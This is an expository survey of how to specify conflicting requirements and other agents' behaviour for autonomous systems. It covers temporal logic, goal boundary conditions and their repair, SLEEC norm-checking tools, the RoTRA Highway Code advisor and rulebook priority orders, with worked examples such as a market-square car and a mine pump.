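# Specifying competing demands and the behaviour of other agents in autonomous systems

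## The problem: demands that conflict and agents nobody controls

An autonomous system is a machine or program that acts with little or no human supervision, such as a driverless car, a delivery drone or a hospital robot. Building or checking one requires a precise statement of what it must do. This statement is hard to write for two reasons. People want several things from the system that it cannot always deliver at once, such as safety and progress. Whether it delivers any of them also depends on what other people and machines do, which neither the system nor its designers control.

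*On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) combines these difficulties into a single open problem. The paper is a roadmap of research questions that grew out of a September 2021 workshop of the UK's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme, and its final version appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in 2024. It lists ten challenges, and the tenth is how to specify competing demands and other agents' behaviour.

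Abeywickrama and colleagues give the example of a driverless car in a busy market square, where people walk slowly across the road wherever they like, without the usual road manners. The safest thing the car can do is wait until the way ahead is completely clear, but it has a better chance of getting through if it creeps forward. They conclude that the safest system need not be the most trusted one, and that following the rules does not by itself make a car acceptable to the people around it. They also note that no written standard covers much of what happens between a car and a crowd, and wonder whether someone would first have to compile a codex of social norms.

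They deliberately left the formal side for later, until researchers better understand what trustworthiness requires. Formal methods for each half of the problem were already years old by then, but the methods for one half conflict with those for the other. The problem remains. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues for a broader view of requirements than conventional software gets, and *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) starts from the observation that a vehicle sometimes cannot even satisfy all its safety requirements at once.

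### Requirements, specifications and assumptions

The basic vocabulary comes from Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson's 1997 article "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering". A requirement describes what people want to be true in the world once the system is running, for example that nobody in the square gets hurt. A specification defines precisely what the system itself must do, for example brake if the detector reports a person within five metres. An environment assumption describes what the surroundings and the other agents will do, for example that people show up on the detector and do not throw themselves in front of the vehicle.

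The requirement is about the market square and the people in it, and need not mention the software. Zave writes in her own summary of the article that the environment is more than the most important thing about requirements, because "it is the only thing". Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, describes a specification as a restricted kind of requirement that a programmer can implement without knowing anything more about the environment. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a set of course definitions drawn from the 1997 article, separates actions that the machine controls from actions that the environment controls. Crossing the road on foot is an action that the environment controls, so a specification for the car cannot prescribe what pedestrians do.

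Zave and Jackson tie the three kinds of statement together in one relation:

D, S ⊨ R

D stands for the assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirement. The sign ⊨ ("entails") means that R holds in every situation where D and S both hold.

Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* illustrates the relation with its running example, an automatic handbrake. The requirement is that the handbrake comes off when the motor speeds up. The software has no direct access to the motor or the brake; it reads one variable from a sensor and sets another that drives the brake. The specification is therefore that when the motor variable is "up", the software sets the brake variable to "off". Two assumptions connect the specification to the requirement. The motor variable is "up" exactly when the motor speeds up, and the brake comes off exactly when its variable is "off". Replacing each variable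 in the specification with the matching physical event then gives the requirement.

The handbrake can fail even though the derivation is correct. People want the brake to release when the driver wants to start. Deriving a specification in terms of the motor requires the assumption that the motor speeds up only when somebody presses the accelerator. On a hot day, the air conditioning also speeds it up, and the software follows its specification and releases the brake when nobody wants the car to move. Jackson's own example, as van Lamsweerde retells it, is an Airbus A320 landing at Warsaw in the rain. Its braking logic may have relied on the assumption that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving along the runway, which is false when the plane is skidding on a film of water.

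Assumptions about people are more problematic, and it is unclear whether they describe behaviour or prescribe it. Van Lamsweerde uses "expectation" for an assumption that prescribes what somebody should do although the machine cannot make them do it. Zave and Jackson treat assumptions as descriptions of the domain. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) records this difference in a note. In the square, "Pedestrians do not step in front of a moving car" could be a prediction, which someone can check by watching pedestrians, or a rule, which someone has to teach and enforce. A safety argument that switches from one meaning to the other is flawed.

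It also matters whether the engineer gets to choose D. In *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering* (2015), engineers start with the requirements and the domain knowledge and look for a specification. In *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012), any pair of assumptions and specification that satisfies the requirements counts as a solution, so an engineer can solve the problem by assuming more. For example, if the engineer assumes that everyone in the square gives way to cars, driving straight on counts as satisfying the requirement, even if the assumption is false.

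In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) used a driving simulator to look for cases where Zave and Jackson's relation fails. Their car had a machine-learned pedestrian detector and a fixed rule for braking. They varied the weather and the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction of crossing, and found that the car sometimes failed to brake as it should for small children, for people crossing from left to right, and in bad weather. They treat a failure as a fault in the system if it occurs under conditions the designers meant to cover, and otherwise as a breach of the assumptions. The possible repairs are to change the system, restate the requirement, or state the assumptions more precisely. They give extreme fog as an example of conditions that nobody had scoped properly. Adding "no extreme fog" to the assumptions, D, restores the entailment, but it protects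 pedestrians in such fog only if the car is also kept off the road in those conditions.

### Demands as formulas over time

Most of the formal methods need the demands in a language that a computer can check. Temporal logic is the usual choice: a formal language for statements about time. Its formulas are true or false of a trajectory, which is one complete course of events, including the movements of all agents. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, survey the main variants. Two operators do most of the work. The box □ means "always", so that (with ¬ for "not")

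□ ¬collision

is true of a trajectory on which the car never hits anyone. The diamond ◇ means "eventually", so that

◇ across

is true if the car reaches the far side at some point, be it in a minute or in a week.

In this simplest variant, linear temporal logic, time moves in steps and every fact is either true or false. Gaps between cars and people are not like that. Signal temporal logic therefore works with quantities that vary continuously, and attaches time limits to the operators:

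□[0,∞) dist(car, pedestrian) ≥ d

This requires a gap of at least d metres from now on. Similarly, ◇[0,120] across requires the car to be across within 120 seconds.

Somebody still has to choose d, because the law usually does not specify it. Sogokon and colleagues report that researchers who formalised German overtaking rules first had to decide what "endangered" means, since the rules forbid endangering a following road user without defining the term.

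Some demands also do not fit a formula of this kind. One trajectory is enough to tell whether the car got across in 120 seconds, but checking whether it took the shortest possible route requires comparing that trajectory with all the others. Collision risk cannot be judged from a single run either, because the car either hits someone or does not, and a risk of 1 in 1,000 only means something over many runs. This limitation matters because people normally express competing demands as "as fast as possible" and "as safe as possible".

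### Three ways for a set of rules to fail

Requirements conflict when they cannot all be met. Some conflicts are plain contradictions. "The car never moves" and "the car eventually reaches the far side" cannot both hold on any trajectory, whatever the crowd does, so somebody has to withdraw or rewrite one of them. Zave and Jackson's relation cannot resolve the conflict, because a consistent D and S never entail a contradiction. An inconsistent D and S entail anything and would therefore count as a solution, so *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering* makes consistency a separate condition.

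Far more often, rules are compatible in some circumstances and conflict in others. The two formulas with numbers require the car to keep d metres from everyone and to be across within 120 seconds. At six in the morning the car does both. At noon, with an unbroken stream of shoppers, it can keep its distance by waiting or meet the deadline by pushing through, but not both. The stream of shoppers is a boundary condition, a circumstance that makes otherwise compatible goals impossible to meet together. Tests on quiet roads will not find such conflicts. Rule 163 of the UK Highway Code, which Abeywickrama and colleagues quote, could also give rise to one. Drivers who have started to overtake should move back to the left as soon as they can, but should not cut in. This is easy when there is a long gap ahead of the slower car. When the gap is short, the driver has to decide how much of one instruction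 to give up for the other.

A system may also be unable to keep rules that are consistent with each other. "Never touch a pedestrian" is a single rule, so there is nothing for it to conflict with, and plenty of trajectories satisfy it. But a pedestrian who lunges at a moving bumper breaks it, however well the car drives. Abeywickrama and colleagues give a starker example, a warehouse robot that must never hit a wall. A program that tries to construct a controller from that rule alone must allow for walls that move and run into the robot. It therefore reports that the specification is not realisable, meaning that no strategy guarantees the rule for every behaviour of the environment. If the specification also assumes that walls stand still, a controller may exist.

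That assumption is reasonable for walls, but the matching assumption about pedestrians is false in a market square. Driving also depends on what others do. The Highway Code tells drivers not to pull out so as to make another driver slow down, but whether the other driver slows down is partly up to that driver. Abeywickrama and colleagues accept that specifying anything here requires assuming limits on what others might do, and add that a broken assumption puts the safety of the whole system in question. Any guarantee about the car's behaviour then applies only if the assumptions about its environment hold.

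A plausible assumption can be useless if the system can make it false. Suppose the guarantee is that there will be no collision if everyone stays d metres away from the car. The car can satisfy this guarantee by driving at people, because that makes the "if" part false. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) rules out assumptions that the system can falsify in this way.

The failures need different fixes. Relaxing the deadline helps the car at noon but not the robot among moving walls. Assuming that the walls stand still helps the robot, but no assumption about other agents will reconcile "never move" with "get across". The market square needs more than one fix at a time, because the crowd both creates the boundary condition and reacts to the car. The conflict between clearance and time is mild if people step aside for a creeping car and severe if they do not. Its severity therefore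 depends on what one assumes about the people, and nobody can entirely settle either the conflict or the assumptions without the other.

### The square in numbers

The methods are easier to compare on the same example. All the numbers in this one are invented. The car has three options and a target crossing time of 120 seconds.

| Option | Collision risk per crossing | Clearance shortfall | Crossing time |
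|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 m | 600 s |
| Creep | 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 m | 90 s |
| Drive on | 1 in 1,000 | 0.8 m | 30 s |

The clearance shortfall is the largest amount by which the gap to any pedestrian falls below the required d. Waiting keeps everyone safe but misses the target by 480 seconds. The zero in the row for waiting depends on the convention that a shopper walking into a stationary car does not count as a collision. The 90 seconds for creeping depend on the shoppers making room.

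How Drive on compares with Creep depends on the wording of the demand for progress. If the demand is to be across within 120 seconds, Drive on has no advantage, because Creep is also on time and has a hundredth of the risk and half the shortfall. If the demand is to be across as soon as possible, Drive on is a minute faster, and someone has to decide how much that minute is worth.

Engineers can remove the conflict between clearance and time by editing the rules, for instance by letting the deadline lapse while the square is full. They can also keep the rules unchanged and rank them by priority in what is called a rulebook, so that no amount of time saved can make up for any added risk. A third option is to give every demand a numerical weight and let the car trade time against clearance and small probabilities of harm.

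Researchers disagree just as much about how to treat the shoppers. Some treat them as opponents who will do the worst that the written assumptions allow, and look for a strategy that works even then. A milder approach assumes that they behave like reasonable road users, and holds the car responsible for its own behaviour. Game theory treats them as players with their own goals, who adjust to the car as it adjusts to them. Researchers can also use data to estimate how likely people are to take different actions, and limit the probability of harm that cannot be ruled out.

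## Removing conflicts by rewriting goals and adding exceptions

Many requirements engineers see a conflict as a defect to be found and removed by changing the text of the requirements before the system runs. Van Lamsweerde, Darimont and Letier (1998), in *Managing conflicts in goal-driven requirements engineering*, argue that successful development depends on resolving such inconsistencies sooner or later. Built this way, the market-square car would never have to weigh its distance from shoppers against its deadline, because someone would already have decided what it should do when the square is full and written that into its rules.

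### Finding the circumstances in which goals clash

The method starts with goals, which van Lamsweerde describes in *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* as the objectives a system should achieve, at any level of abstraction. Engineers also list domain properties (Dom), which describe how the system's surroundings behave and serve the same purpose as the assumptions D in Zave and Jackson's relation.

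Goals diverge if they have at least one boundary condition. Carvalho, Degiovanni and colleagues (2023), in *ACoRe*, restate the 1998 definition in temporal logic. For goals G₁ to Gₙ, a formula BC is a boundary condition if it meets these clauses:

- Inconsistency: {Dom, BC, G₁ ∧ … ∧ Gₙ} ⊨ false. When BC holds, nothing can satisfy all the goals.
- Minimality: for each i, {Dom, BC, all goals except Gᵢ} ⊭ false. Dropping any one goal makes the rest achievable again.
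- Non-triviality: BC ≠ ¬(G₁ ∧ … ∧ Gₙ). BC must not be the bare statement that some goal fails.

The standard example is the controller of a pump in a mine. High water (h) can flood the mine, and running the pump (p) in the presence of methane (m) can cause an explosion. With ○ for "at the next step", the specification is:

Dom: □((p ∧ ○p) → ○○¬h)

G₁: □(m → ○¬p)

G₂: □(h → ○p)

The domain property describes what the pump does: after two steps of pumping in a row, the water is no longer high. G₁ keeps the pump off when there is methane, and G₂ switches it on when the water is high. These goals are consistent, because a mine where the water never rises satisfies both. They have a boundary condition all the same:

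BC = ◇(h ∧ m)

If high water and methane ever occur together, G₁ requires the pump to be off at the next step and G₂ requires it to be on. Removing either goal would allow the controller to satisfy the other, so BC is minimal. It is also non-trivial because it describes the state of the mine, not a failure of the controller.

The result depends on Dom, just as the clash in the market square depends on whether shoppers move aside. In a mine where methane and high water never occur together, Dom would rule out BC, and this conflict would not exist.

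The 1998 work found boundary conditions by matching goals against a catalogue of patterns. In one pattern, one goal requires that P eventually leads to Q, another permanently forbids S once R has happened, and Q cannot happen without S. The boundary condition is then ◇(P ∧ R). An engineer who recognises the pattern can take the boundary condition directly from the catalogue, but the catalogue doesn't help with goals that match none of its patterns.

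Degiovanni, Molina and colleagues (2018) replaced the catalogue with a genetic algorithm. It varies and recombines a population of candidate formulas, guiding the search with a satisfiability checker, a program that determines whether any trajectory makes a formula true. In their case studies, the algorithm found boundary conditions that related methods could not generate, and it worked on specifications that those methods could not handle.

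A search of this kind is incomplete: if it finds nothing, the goals may still conflict. It can also find too much. *Identifying Boundary Conditions with the Syntax and Semantic Information of Goals* (2022) gives another boundary condition for the mine-pump goals:

(h ∧ ○¬p) ∨ ◇(m ∧ ○p)

This formula is true if the controller breaks G₂ at the first step or breaks G₁ at any time. It differs from the negation of the goals only in lacking one ◇, which is enough to satisfy the non-triviality clause. It gives an engineer no information about methane and high water occurring together. The 2022 paper therefore questions whether the formulas from the genetic search are much use for debugging, and proposes building boundary conditions from the syntax of the goals.

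### Repairing the goals

Once engineers know the boundary condition, they can weaken, strengthen or delete a goal, or add a new one. They can also change the mine. Better ventilation might keep methane away from the pump, which would change Dom but not the goals.

Carvalho and colleagues quote two repairs that other researchers wrote by hand. One weakens the pumping goal to

□(h ∧ ¬m → ○p)

so that the pump stays off when both dangers are present. The other weakens the methane goal to

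□(m ∧ ¬h → ○¬p)

so that the pump runs when both are present. As logic, one repair is as good as the other. In the mine, one accepts the risk of a flood and the other accepts the risk of an explosion.

ACoRe is a program that searches for such repairs automatically. It takes the goals, the domain properties and a list of known boundary conditions, and makes small changes to the text of the goals. It never suggests ventilation, because that would mean changing the domain properties, which describe the world. A candidate counts as a resolution if it is consistent with Dom, is consistent with the boundary condition, and stays close to the original goals. ACoRe measures closeness by the number of edits to the text and by an estimate of how many of the original behaviours survive. The closeness requirement is based on the assumption that the engineer is competent and the original specification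 is nearly right.

Carvalho and colleagues tried ACoRe on 25 specifications from the literature and obtained resolutions for all of them. For the mine pump, it can produce both handwritten repairs. Across the experiments, the genetic algorithms produced close matches for three of the eight handwritten repairs available for comparison. A repair that differs from the handwritten one is not necessarily worse, but someone who knows the mine has to judge it.

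The test for a resolution is also lenient. It requires only that some trajectory satisfies the new goals and the boundary condition together. Suppose a repair leaves the methane goal as it is and delays the pump by one more step:

□(h → ○○p)

This passes the check if the methane clears in time. If the methane lasts for two steps, the original conflict returns, because the pump must be both on and off at the second step. The checker can pick a case where the methane clears in time, which the controller cannot do. A specification can therefore have none of the conflicts on the engineer's list and still be unrealisable, like the warehouse robot's rule when walls can move.

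### Keeping a record of who gave way

People can't use logic alone to choose between a flood and an explosion, so they have to negotiate, and often there is no record of why one side gave way. In *ArgRE*, Cheng, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a system in which language models negotiate requirements and the outcome is recorded as a formal argument. Five agents propose requirements from different standpoints, including safety, efficiency and energy use, and criticise one another's proposals. Every proposal, criticism and revision becomes an argument, and a criticism attacks the proposal it objects to. ArgRE accepts an argument if nothing attacks it, or if each of its attackers is attacked by an argument already accepted. The scheme comes from Dung's theory of abstract argumentation.

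In one worked example, a safety agent wants to allow 500 milliseconds for combining and double-checking a car's sensor data. An efficiency agent objects that this is too slow because the car plans its movements every 30 milliseconds. After two revisions, they agree on a fast path that takes at most 30 milliseconds and succeeds at least 99% of the time, a slower check that runs alongside it and takes up to 500 milliseconds, and a fallback. An auditor can follow each step from the first proposal to the last.

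As an odd side effect, the formal scheme accepts the original 500-millisecond proposal as well as the final design. The efficiency agent's objection and the first revision both attacked that proposal, but later arguments defeated both attackers, so the scheme accepts it again. Cheng and colleagues describe the proposal as a record of the original intention and merge it into the final requirement at a later stage, although elsewhere in the paper they leave it out of the accepted set.

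Three raters scored how well the results were justified on a scale from 1 to 5. ArgRE averaged 4.32, against 3.07 for a version without formal argumentation. These scores are weaker evidence than they appear because the raters saw the argument graph in one condition and only a list of requirements in the other, and their agreement was low (0.33 on a measure where 1 is perfect). ArgRE could reconstruct a complete trail for only 40.9% of the requirements it accepted. Its requirements covered 84.7% of the applicable regulatory clauses, compared with 98.2% without argumentation, because it discards requirements that were not defended well enough. That difference fell just short of statistical significance. Cheng and colleagues do not claim that disagreements between language models resemble those between real stakeholders.

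Mutual attacks are harder to resolve. When a fast path for the sensors conflicted with a limit on power consumption, the cautious version of the scheme rejected both and flagged the gap for a person to settle. The bolder version kept the fast path, but only because someone had ranked safety above efficiency and efficiency above energy use.

### Rules that contain their own exceptions

Lawyers, ethicists and carers do not normally write temporal logic. Researchers at the University of York and their partners designed a small language in which such people can write social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) norms. Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) report in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* that these specialists strongly preferred it to the alternatives because it makes rules with many exceptions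 easier to read.

One of the test cases is a robot that helps people with physical impairments to get dressed. Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, print this rule among their examples for an assistive robot:

`when DressingStarted and (roomTemperature < MIN_TEMP and userUnderDressed) then DressingComplete within 1 minute`

The word "when" introduces the trigger, DressingStarted, which is an event, something that happens at an instant. The conditions after it are measures, values that the robot can look up at any time, and MIN_TEMP is a constant set to 16 in the specification. "Then" introduces the response, also an event, and "within" gives its deadline. In ordinary English, if the room is cold and the user has too little on when dressing begins, the robot has a minute to finish.

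Exceptions start with "unless". The technical name for such a clause is a defeater: it states when a rule does not apply, or what replaces it. Getir Yaman and colleagues illustrate defeaters with a firefighting drone whose alarm warns people that it is filming:

`when CameraStart then SoundAlarm unless personNearby then GoHome unless temperature > 35`

If nobody is near and the air is cool, the drone sounds its alarm when the camera starts. If somebody is near, a loud alarm would be antisocial, so the drone flies home instead. Above 35 °C, the last clause overrides both requirements without replacing them, so the drone may film without sounding the alarm or flying home. The reasoning is that such heat means a fire, and that a fire matters more than a bystander's privacy. The rule therefore implicitly ranks privacy below firefighting.

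### Checking the rules by machine

A rule of this kind is easy to read on its own, but its interactions with other rules can be hard to see. The York group's first tool, SLEECVAL, looks for these interactions by translating every rule into tock-CSP. CSP (communicating sequential processes) is a process algebra, a notation for the sequences of events that a component allows. Tock-CSP is a timed version that adds an event called "tock" to mark the passing of one unit of time.

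In the dressing robot example, one rule gives the robot three seconds to open the curtains on request, and another forbids opening them while the user is undressed. The tool checks the rules for conflict by running them as processes side by side, where an event can occur only if both allow it. If an undressed user asks for the curtains to be opened and three tocks pass, the first rule blocks a fourth tock until the curtains are open, and the second blocks the curtains from opening, so no event is possible. An existing model checker, FDR, reports this deadlock and the sequence of events that led to it.

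A rule is redundant if it forbids nothing that another rule already allows. For example, a rule with a later deadline is redundant beside an otherwise identical rule with an earlier one.

Getir Yaman and colleagues chose tock-CSP because it supports both this check and the later check of whether a design for the robot obeys the rules. They argue that temporal logic would have directly supported only the later check. That seems to understate what temporal logic can do, since the goal-conflict researchers routinely use it to check sets of requirements for consistency.

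SLEECVAL compares rules two at a time, so it misses some conflicts that involve three or more. For example, one rule might require a drone either to sound its alarm within two seconds or to turn for home at once. A second forbids the alarm near people, and a third forbids flying home while firefighters are working at the base. The drone can obey any two of these rules, but it cannot obey all three when people are nearby and firefighters are working at the base.

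LEGOS-SLEEC, from the University of Toronto, avoids this by translating the entire rule set into first-order logic and checking it as a whole. Besides redundancy, it looks for rules whose trigger always leads to a violation and for rules that conflict only in some situations. It also checks the rules against what stakeholders want from the system. A rule set is insufficient if the system can obey every rule and still do something stakeholders have listed as undesirable, and too restrictive if obeying every rule makes some desired behaviour impossible.

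| Rules checked | Tool | Number of rules | Problems found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dressing robot | SLEECVAL | 9 | 4 conflicting pairs, 2 redundant pairs |
| Firefighting drone | SLEECVAL | 7 | 1 conflict, 7 redundancies |
| Several systems, rules by eight specialists | LEGOS-SLEEC | 233 | 40 problems |

The tools' counts are not comparable, because SLEECVAL counts pairs of rules and LEGOS-SLEEC checks for more kinds of problem. But they suggest that conflicts are common even in very small rule sets. The first version of the dressing robot's rules had nine rules, which make 36 pairs, and four of those pairs conflicted.

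The specialists who wrote the 233 rules, including an ethicist, a lawyer, a psychologist and a doctor, had trouble with the tool's reports, which listed the value of every measure at each moment of a conflict, although only a few values mattered. Kolyakov and colleagues removed the irrelevant values and tested the new reports on four people, who all resolved the problems faster. But each person used the old and new versions on different systems, and the new version also completed rules automatically as people typed, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the clearer reports.

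### A care robot's rules, before and after

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) arranges these methods into a five-stage process. Engineers list what the agent can perceive and do. Specialists and users turn broad principles into rules. The tools check the rules, engineers build them into the agent, and a final check compares the design with the rules. If any stage fails permanently, the project stops. Calinescu and colleagues count this as a success because it keeps an agent that would violate people's norms out of use. *The SLEEC Framework for Normative Requirements Engineering* (Ribeiro, Calinescu and Cavalcanti, 2026) teaches the same approach in a tutorial on the dressing robot.

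The running example in the five-stage process is a robot that looks after a person at home. When the smoke detector goes off, the robot must call the emergency services within two minutes. When it finds the person on the floor, it must call the emergency services within four minutes, unless the person does not agree, in which case it must not call during those four minutes.

These rules conflict. If the person falls and refuses help, and the smoke detector goes off a minute later, the smoke rule requires a call by the third minute, but the refusal forbids one until the fourth. Calinescu and colleagues propose shortening the ban to one minute. This removes the conflict because the earliest possible deadline under the smoke rule is two minutes after the fall.

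But this repair also weakens the person's refusal when there is no fire, which is the case for most falls. The refusal used to bind the robot for four minutes and now binds it for one. An exception for smoke would have removed the conflict and left the refusal intact the rest of the time. The conflict checker does not measure this loss and accepts either repair, just as ACoRe accepts either repair to the mine pump, so the stakeholders have to look at what a repair does in the cases that were never in conflict.

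LEGOS-SLEEC exposed a different problem, in which the robot would have treated an unconscious person's silence as refusal and not called for help. The repaired rule forbids the call only if the person is responsive and does not agree. An added condition like this can require a new component, because the robot must now be able to ask whether the person is all right and recognise whether they answer.

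The final stage can catch design mistakes even when the rules are sound. In an example from Calinescu and colleagues, engineers have accidentally made the robot finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The checker produces a run in which the person falls while the robot is fetching ingredients for a meal, and the robot takes five minutes to call for help when the rule allows only four.

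### Duties that begin when another duty fails

Some duties arise only because somebody has done something wrong. Philosophers call these contrary-to-duty obligations. For example, a driver must not hit anyone, but a driver who has hit someone must stop.

Temporal logic on its own handles such duties badly. Suppose the specification for a car is

□¬hit ∧ □(hit → ○stop)

As long as the car hits nobody, the duty to stop is satisfied automatically, because its "if" part never comes true. Once the car has hit somebody, the ban on collisions is false, so the whole specification is false whether the car stops or drives away. The formula is therefore equivalent to □¬hit alone, and a check for redundant rules, meaning rules whose removal allows no new behaviour, would mark the duty to stop for deletion.

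An engineer could instead delete the ban and keep □(hit → ○stop), but then a car that runs somebody over and stops would satisfy the specification.

The SLEEC language uses "otherwise" to specify what should happen when a duty is not met. For example, one rule requires the drone to sound an alarm within two seconds, otherwise fly home. Getir Yaman and colleagues had in mind cases where the loudspeaker is broken or another rule forbids the alarm because somebody is too close. Flying home is an acceptable substitute in those cases, so treating it as full compliance does no harm, but stopping would not be an acceptable substitute for not hitting people.

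Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, separates what ought to happen from what does happen. It can therefore record that the car has broken a rule and still has a duty, although its simplest versions produce paradoxes when they handle duties that arise after a violation. Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022), in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, mention earlier work that encoded Queensland's overtaking rules in a deontic logic with exceptions. Rulebooks instead measure how badly a trajectory breaks each rule, so stopping after a collision can count as better than driving away.

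### When the exceptions run out

Any exception can also create a new conflict. This happened in two systems whose rules would have been compatible without their exceptions. In the firefighting drone, one rule required an alarm when the battery was critically low and a person was nearby, but an exception to another rule forbade the alarm near people. In the care robot, the smoke rule conflicted with the exception for people who refuse help.

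This problem gets worse as rule sets use more measures. Those in the Toronto group's collection use 25 on average, which would describe more than 33 million situations even if each measure could only be true or false. A computer can search these situations, but a committee of lawyers and carers can't picture them all. The number of pairwise checks grows more slowly. A set of 200 rules has 19,900 pairs, and SLEECVAL's developers estimated that checking a set of that size would take no more than tens of minutes on a laptop.

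The market square shows how a simple exception leads to others. If the deadline lapses while the square is full, the car has no reason to move at noon and could wait until the stalls close. So somebody adds a rule that the car may creep forward after ten minutes. Further rules then have to make it stop near small children and move out of the way of an ambulance. The car must be able to measure the conditions in each rule reliably, and "full" needs a definition.

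A rule has no exception for a situation that nobody thought of. Calinescu and colleagues cite Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can describe what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance, and admit that it is hard to say when a rule set is sufficient. In an unforeseen situation, the system may apply a rule that its writers would have suspended, or there may be no rule that applies, in which case the specification permits anything.

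Defenders of the approach can reply that checking at least exposes the gap before a robot is deployed. The example of the unconscious person on the floor supports this. Stakeholders wrote a reasonable rule about consent, and the tool showed that it made a rescue impossible. A system that settles conflicts as they arise might have made the same mistake in someone's home, with no written rule to identify afterwards as the cause.

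I think this reply holds only for conflicts between things that people have written down. The tool found the problem because somebody had stated that the robot must be able to summon help for an unresponsive person. If nobody had listed that purpose, the rule set would have passed. The same limit applies to the measures, because a checker cannot construct a situation from facts missing from its vocabulary.

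Calinescu and colleagues list further gaps in the process. Stakeholders may never agree on the rules because they interpret the same value differently, and they have no formal criterion for when to stop deliberating. A user's own customs and preferences may become known only after the robot is deployed. Updating the rules then, or weakening them at run time, puts the guarantees from earlier checks at risk.

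The UK Highway Code is a useful test because people have been adding exceptions to it for decades. Collenette and colleagues went through all 307 of its rules by hand and built a prototype called RoTRA (Rules of the Road Advisor). They left out rules that make no sense for a driverless car, such as the one about tinted glasses, and split others into several parts, ending up with 313 rules in the programming language Prolog. The car sends RoTRA its beliefs about the situation and its intentions, and RoTRA returns a list of actions, each labelled "must" if the law requires it or "should" if the Code only recommends it. For example, in seriously reduced visibility, turning on headlights is labelled "must" and turning on fog lights "should".

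RoTRA does not check whether the actions on its list conflict. If a "must" clashes with a "should", Collenette and colleagues expect the choice to be straightforward. If two "should" rules clash, the car decides which to follow, if either. They say their notation would allow a consistency check, which would be practical because there are few "must" rules. They also noticed an unwritten hierarchy in the Code, in which a police officer directing traffic overrides temporary signs, which override permanent signs, which override the everyday rules. The prototype does not represent this hierarchy explicitly.

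The "should" rules strongly affect how a car drives. Collenette and colleagues compared two simulated drivers in a simple grid world, one that followed all of RoTRA's advice and one, called "morally bankrupt", that followed only the "must" rules. Both stopped at red lights, but the morally bankrupt driver stayed in the overtaking lane after passing a slower car, and turned right across oncoming traffic without leaving it any room. Three small scenarios are limited evidence about real roads, but they show why a car cannot ignore the "should" rules when they are inconvenient. Much of considerate driving is in these rules, and when two of them clash, RoTRA does not specify which one to break.

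## Ranking demands by strict priority

Other researchers accept that rules will conflict and do not try to remove every conflict in advance. They want the specification to state which rule a car should break when it cannot keep them all, and how. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) holds that engineers generally cannot guarantee every rule under all conditions, and therefore need to be able to justify violations formally.

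Censi, Slutsky and colleagues proposed the rulebook for this purpose in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). They worked at nuTonomy, a developer of self-driving cars, and used rulebooks on the company's vehicles. Their method has no concept of an infeasible specification, because sometimes every possible outcome is terrible and the car still has to choose the least terrible one.

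### Measuring how badly a trajectory breaks a rule

In a rulebook, a rule r is a violation measure. It assigns every trajectory x a number r(x), which is zero if x complies fully and grows as the violation gets worse.

The choice of measure matters most once the car has to break the rule. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, an engineer could assign a score of 0 to trajectories that stay below the limit and 1 to all others. But then a car that has exceeded the limit for one second gets the same score even if it speeds for the rest of the trip. Censi and colleagues suggest measuring the time spent above the limit, or multiplying that time by the largest excess speed. Ten seconds at 46 km/h and ten seconds at 90 km/h both score 10 if only time is measured, but they score 10 and 450 with the product.

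For collisions with people, one suggested measure of severity is the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. Under this measure, a car that cannot avoid hitting someone still does better by braking, whereas it would violate the formula □¬hit whether or not it braked.

### From ranked rules to ranked trajectories

A rulebook also contains a priority order. For any two rules, the designer can rank one above the other, give them equal rank, or leave them unranked. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* gives an example of each. Avoiding collisions ranks above using turn signals correctly, keeping to the drivable area has the same rank as respecting the lane direction, and the safety of property and the safety of animals are left unranked relative to each other.

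The order on rules then determines an order on trajectories. Trajectory x is at least as good as y, written x ≲ y, if:

for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a rule r′ ranked above r with r′(x) < r′(y)

In words, x ≲ y means that for every rule on which x does worse than y, x does better on a more important rule. If x ≲ y holds but y ≲ x does not, x is strictly better. Censi and colleagues prove that these comparisons never form a cycle, and that two trajectories tie only if they have the same score on every rule. If the designer ranks every rule above or below every other, the result is strict priority. The car compares two trajectories on the top rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie, as a dictionary orders words by first letter and then by second.

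Their main example is a car with an obstacle in its lane and four possible trajectories.

| Trajectory | Blocked by the obstacle | Crosses the lane boundary | Too close to the obstacle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 | second shortest |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0 | second longest |
| d | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

Trajectory a gets stuck behind the obstacle, b squeezes past it within the lane, and c and d leave the lane to keep their distance. The rulebook ranks blockage highest and length lowest, and places lane keeping and clearance in between without ranking either above the other.

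All the other trajectories are better than a. They are longer, and c and d also cross the lane boundary, but a is blocked and blockage outranks everything else. Trajectory c is better than d because it is shorter and they are otherwise equal. Trajectories b and c are unranked. Trajectory b is worse on clearance, and no rule above clearance favours it, since neither trajectory is blocked. Trajectory c is worse on lane keeping, and no rule above lane keeping favours it. Trajectories b and d are unranked for the same reasons. The rulebook therefore eliminates a and d, and the car may take either b or c.

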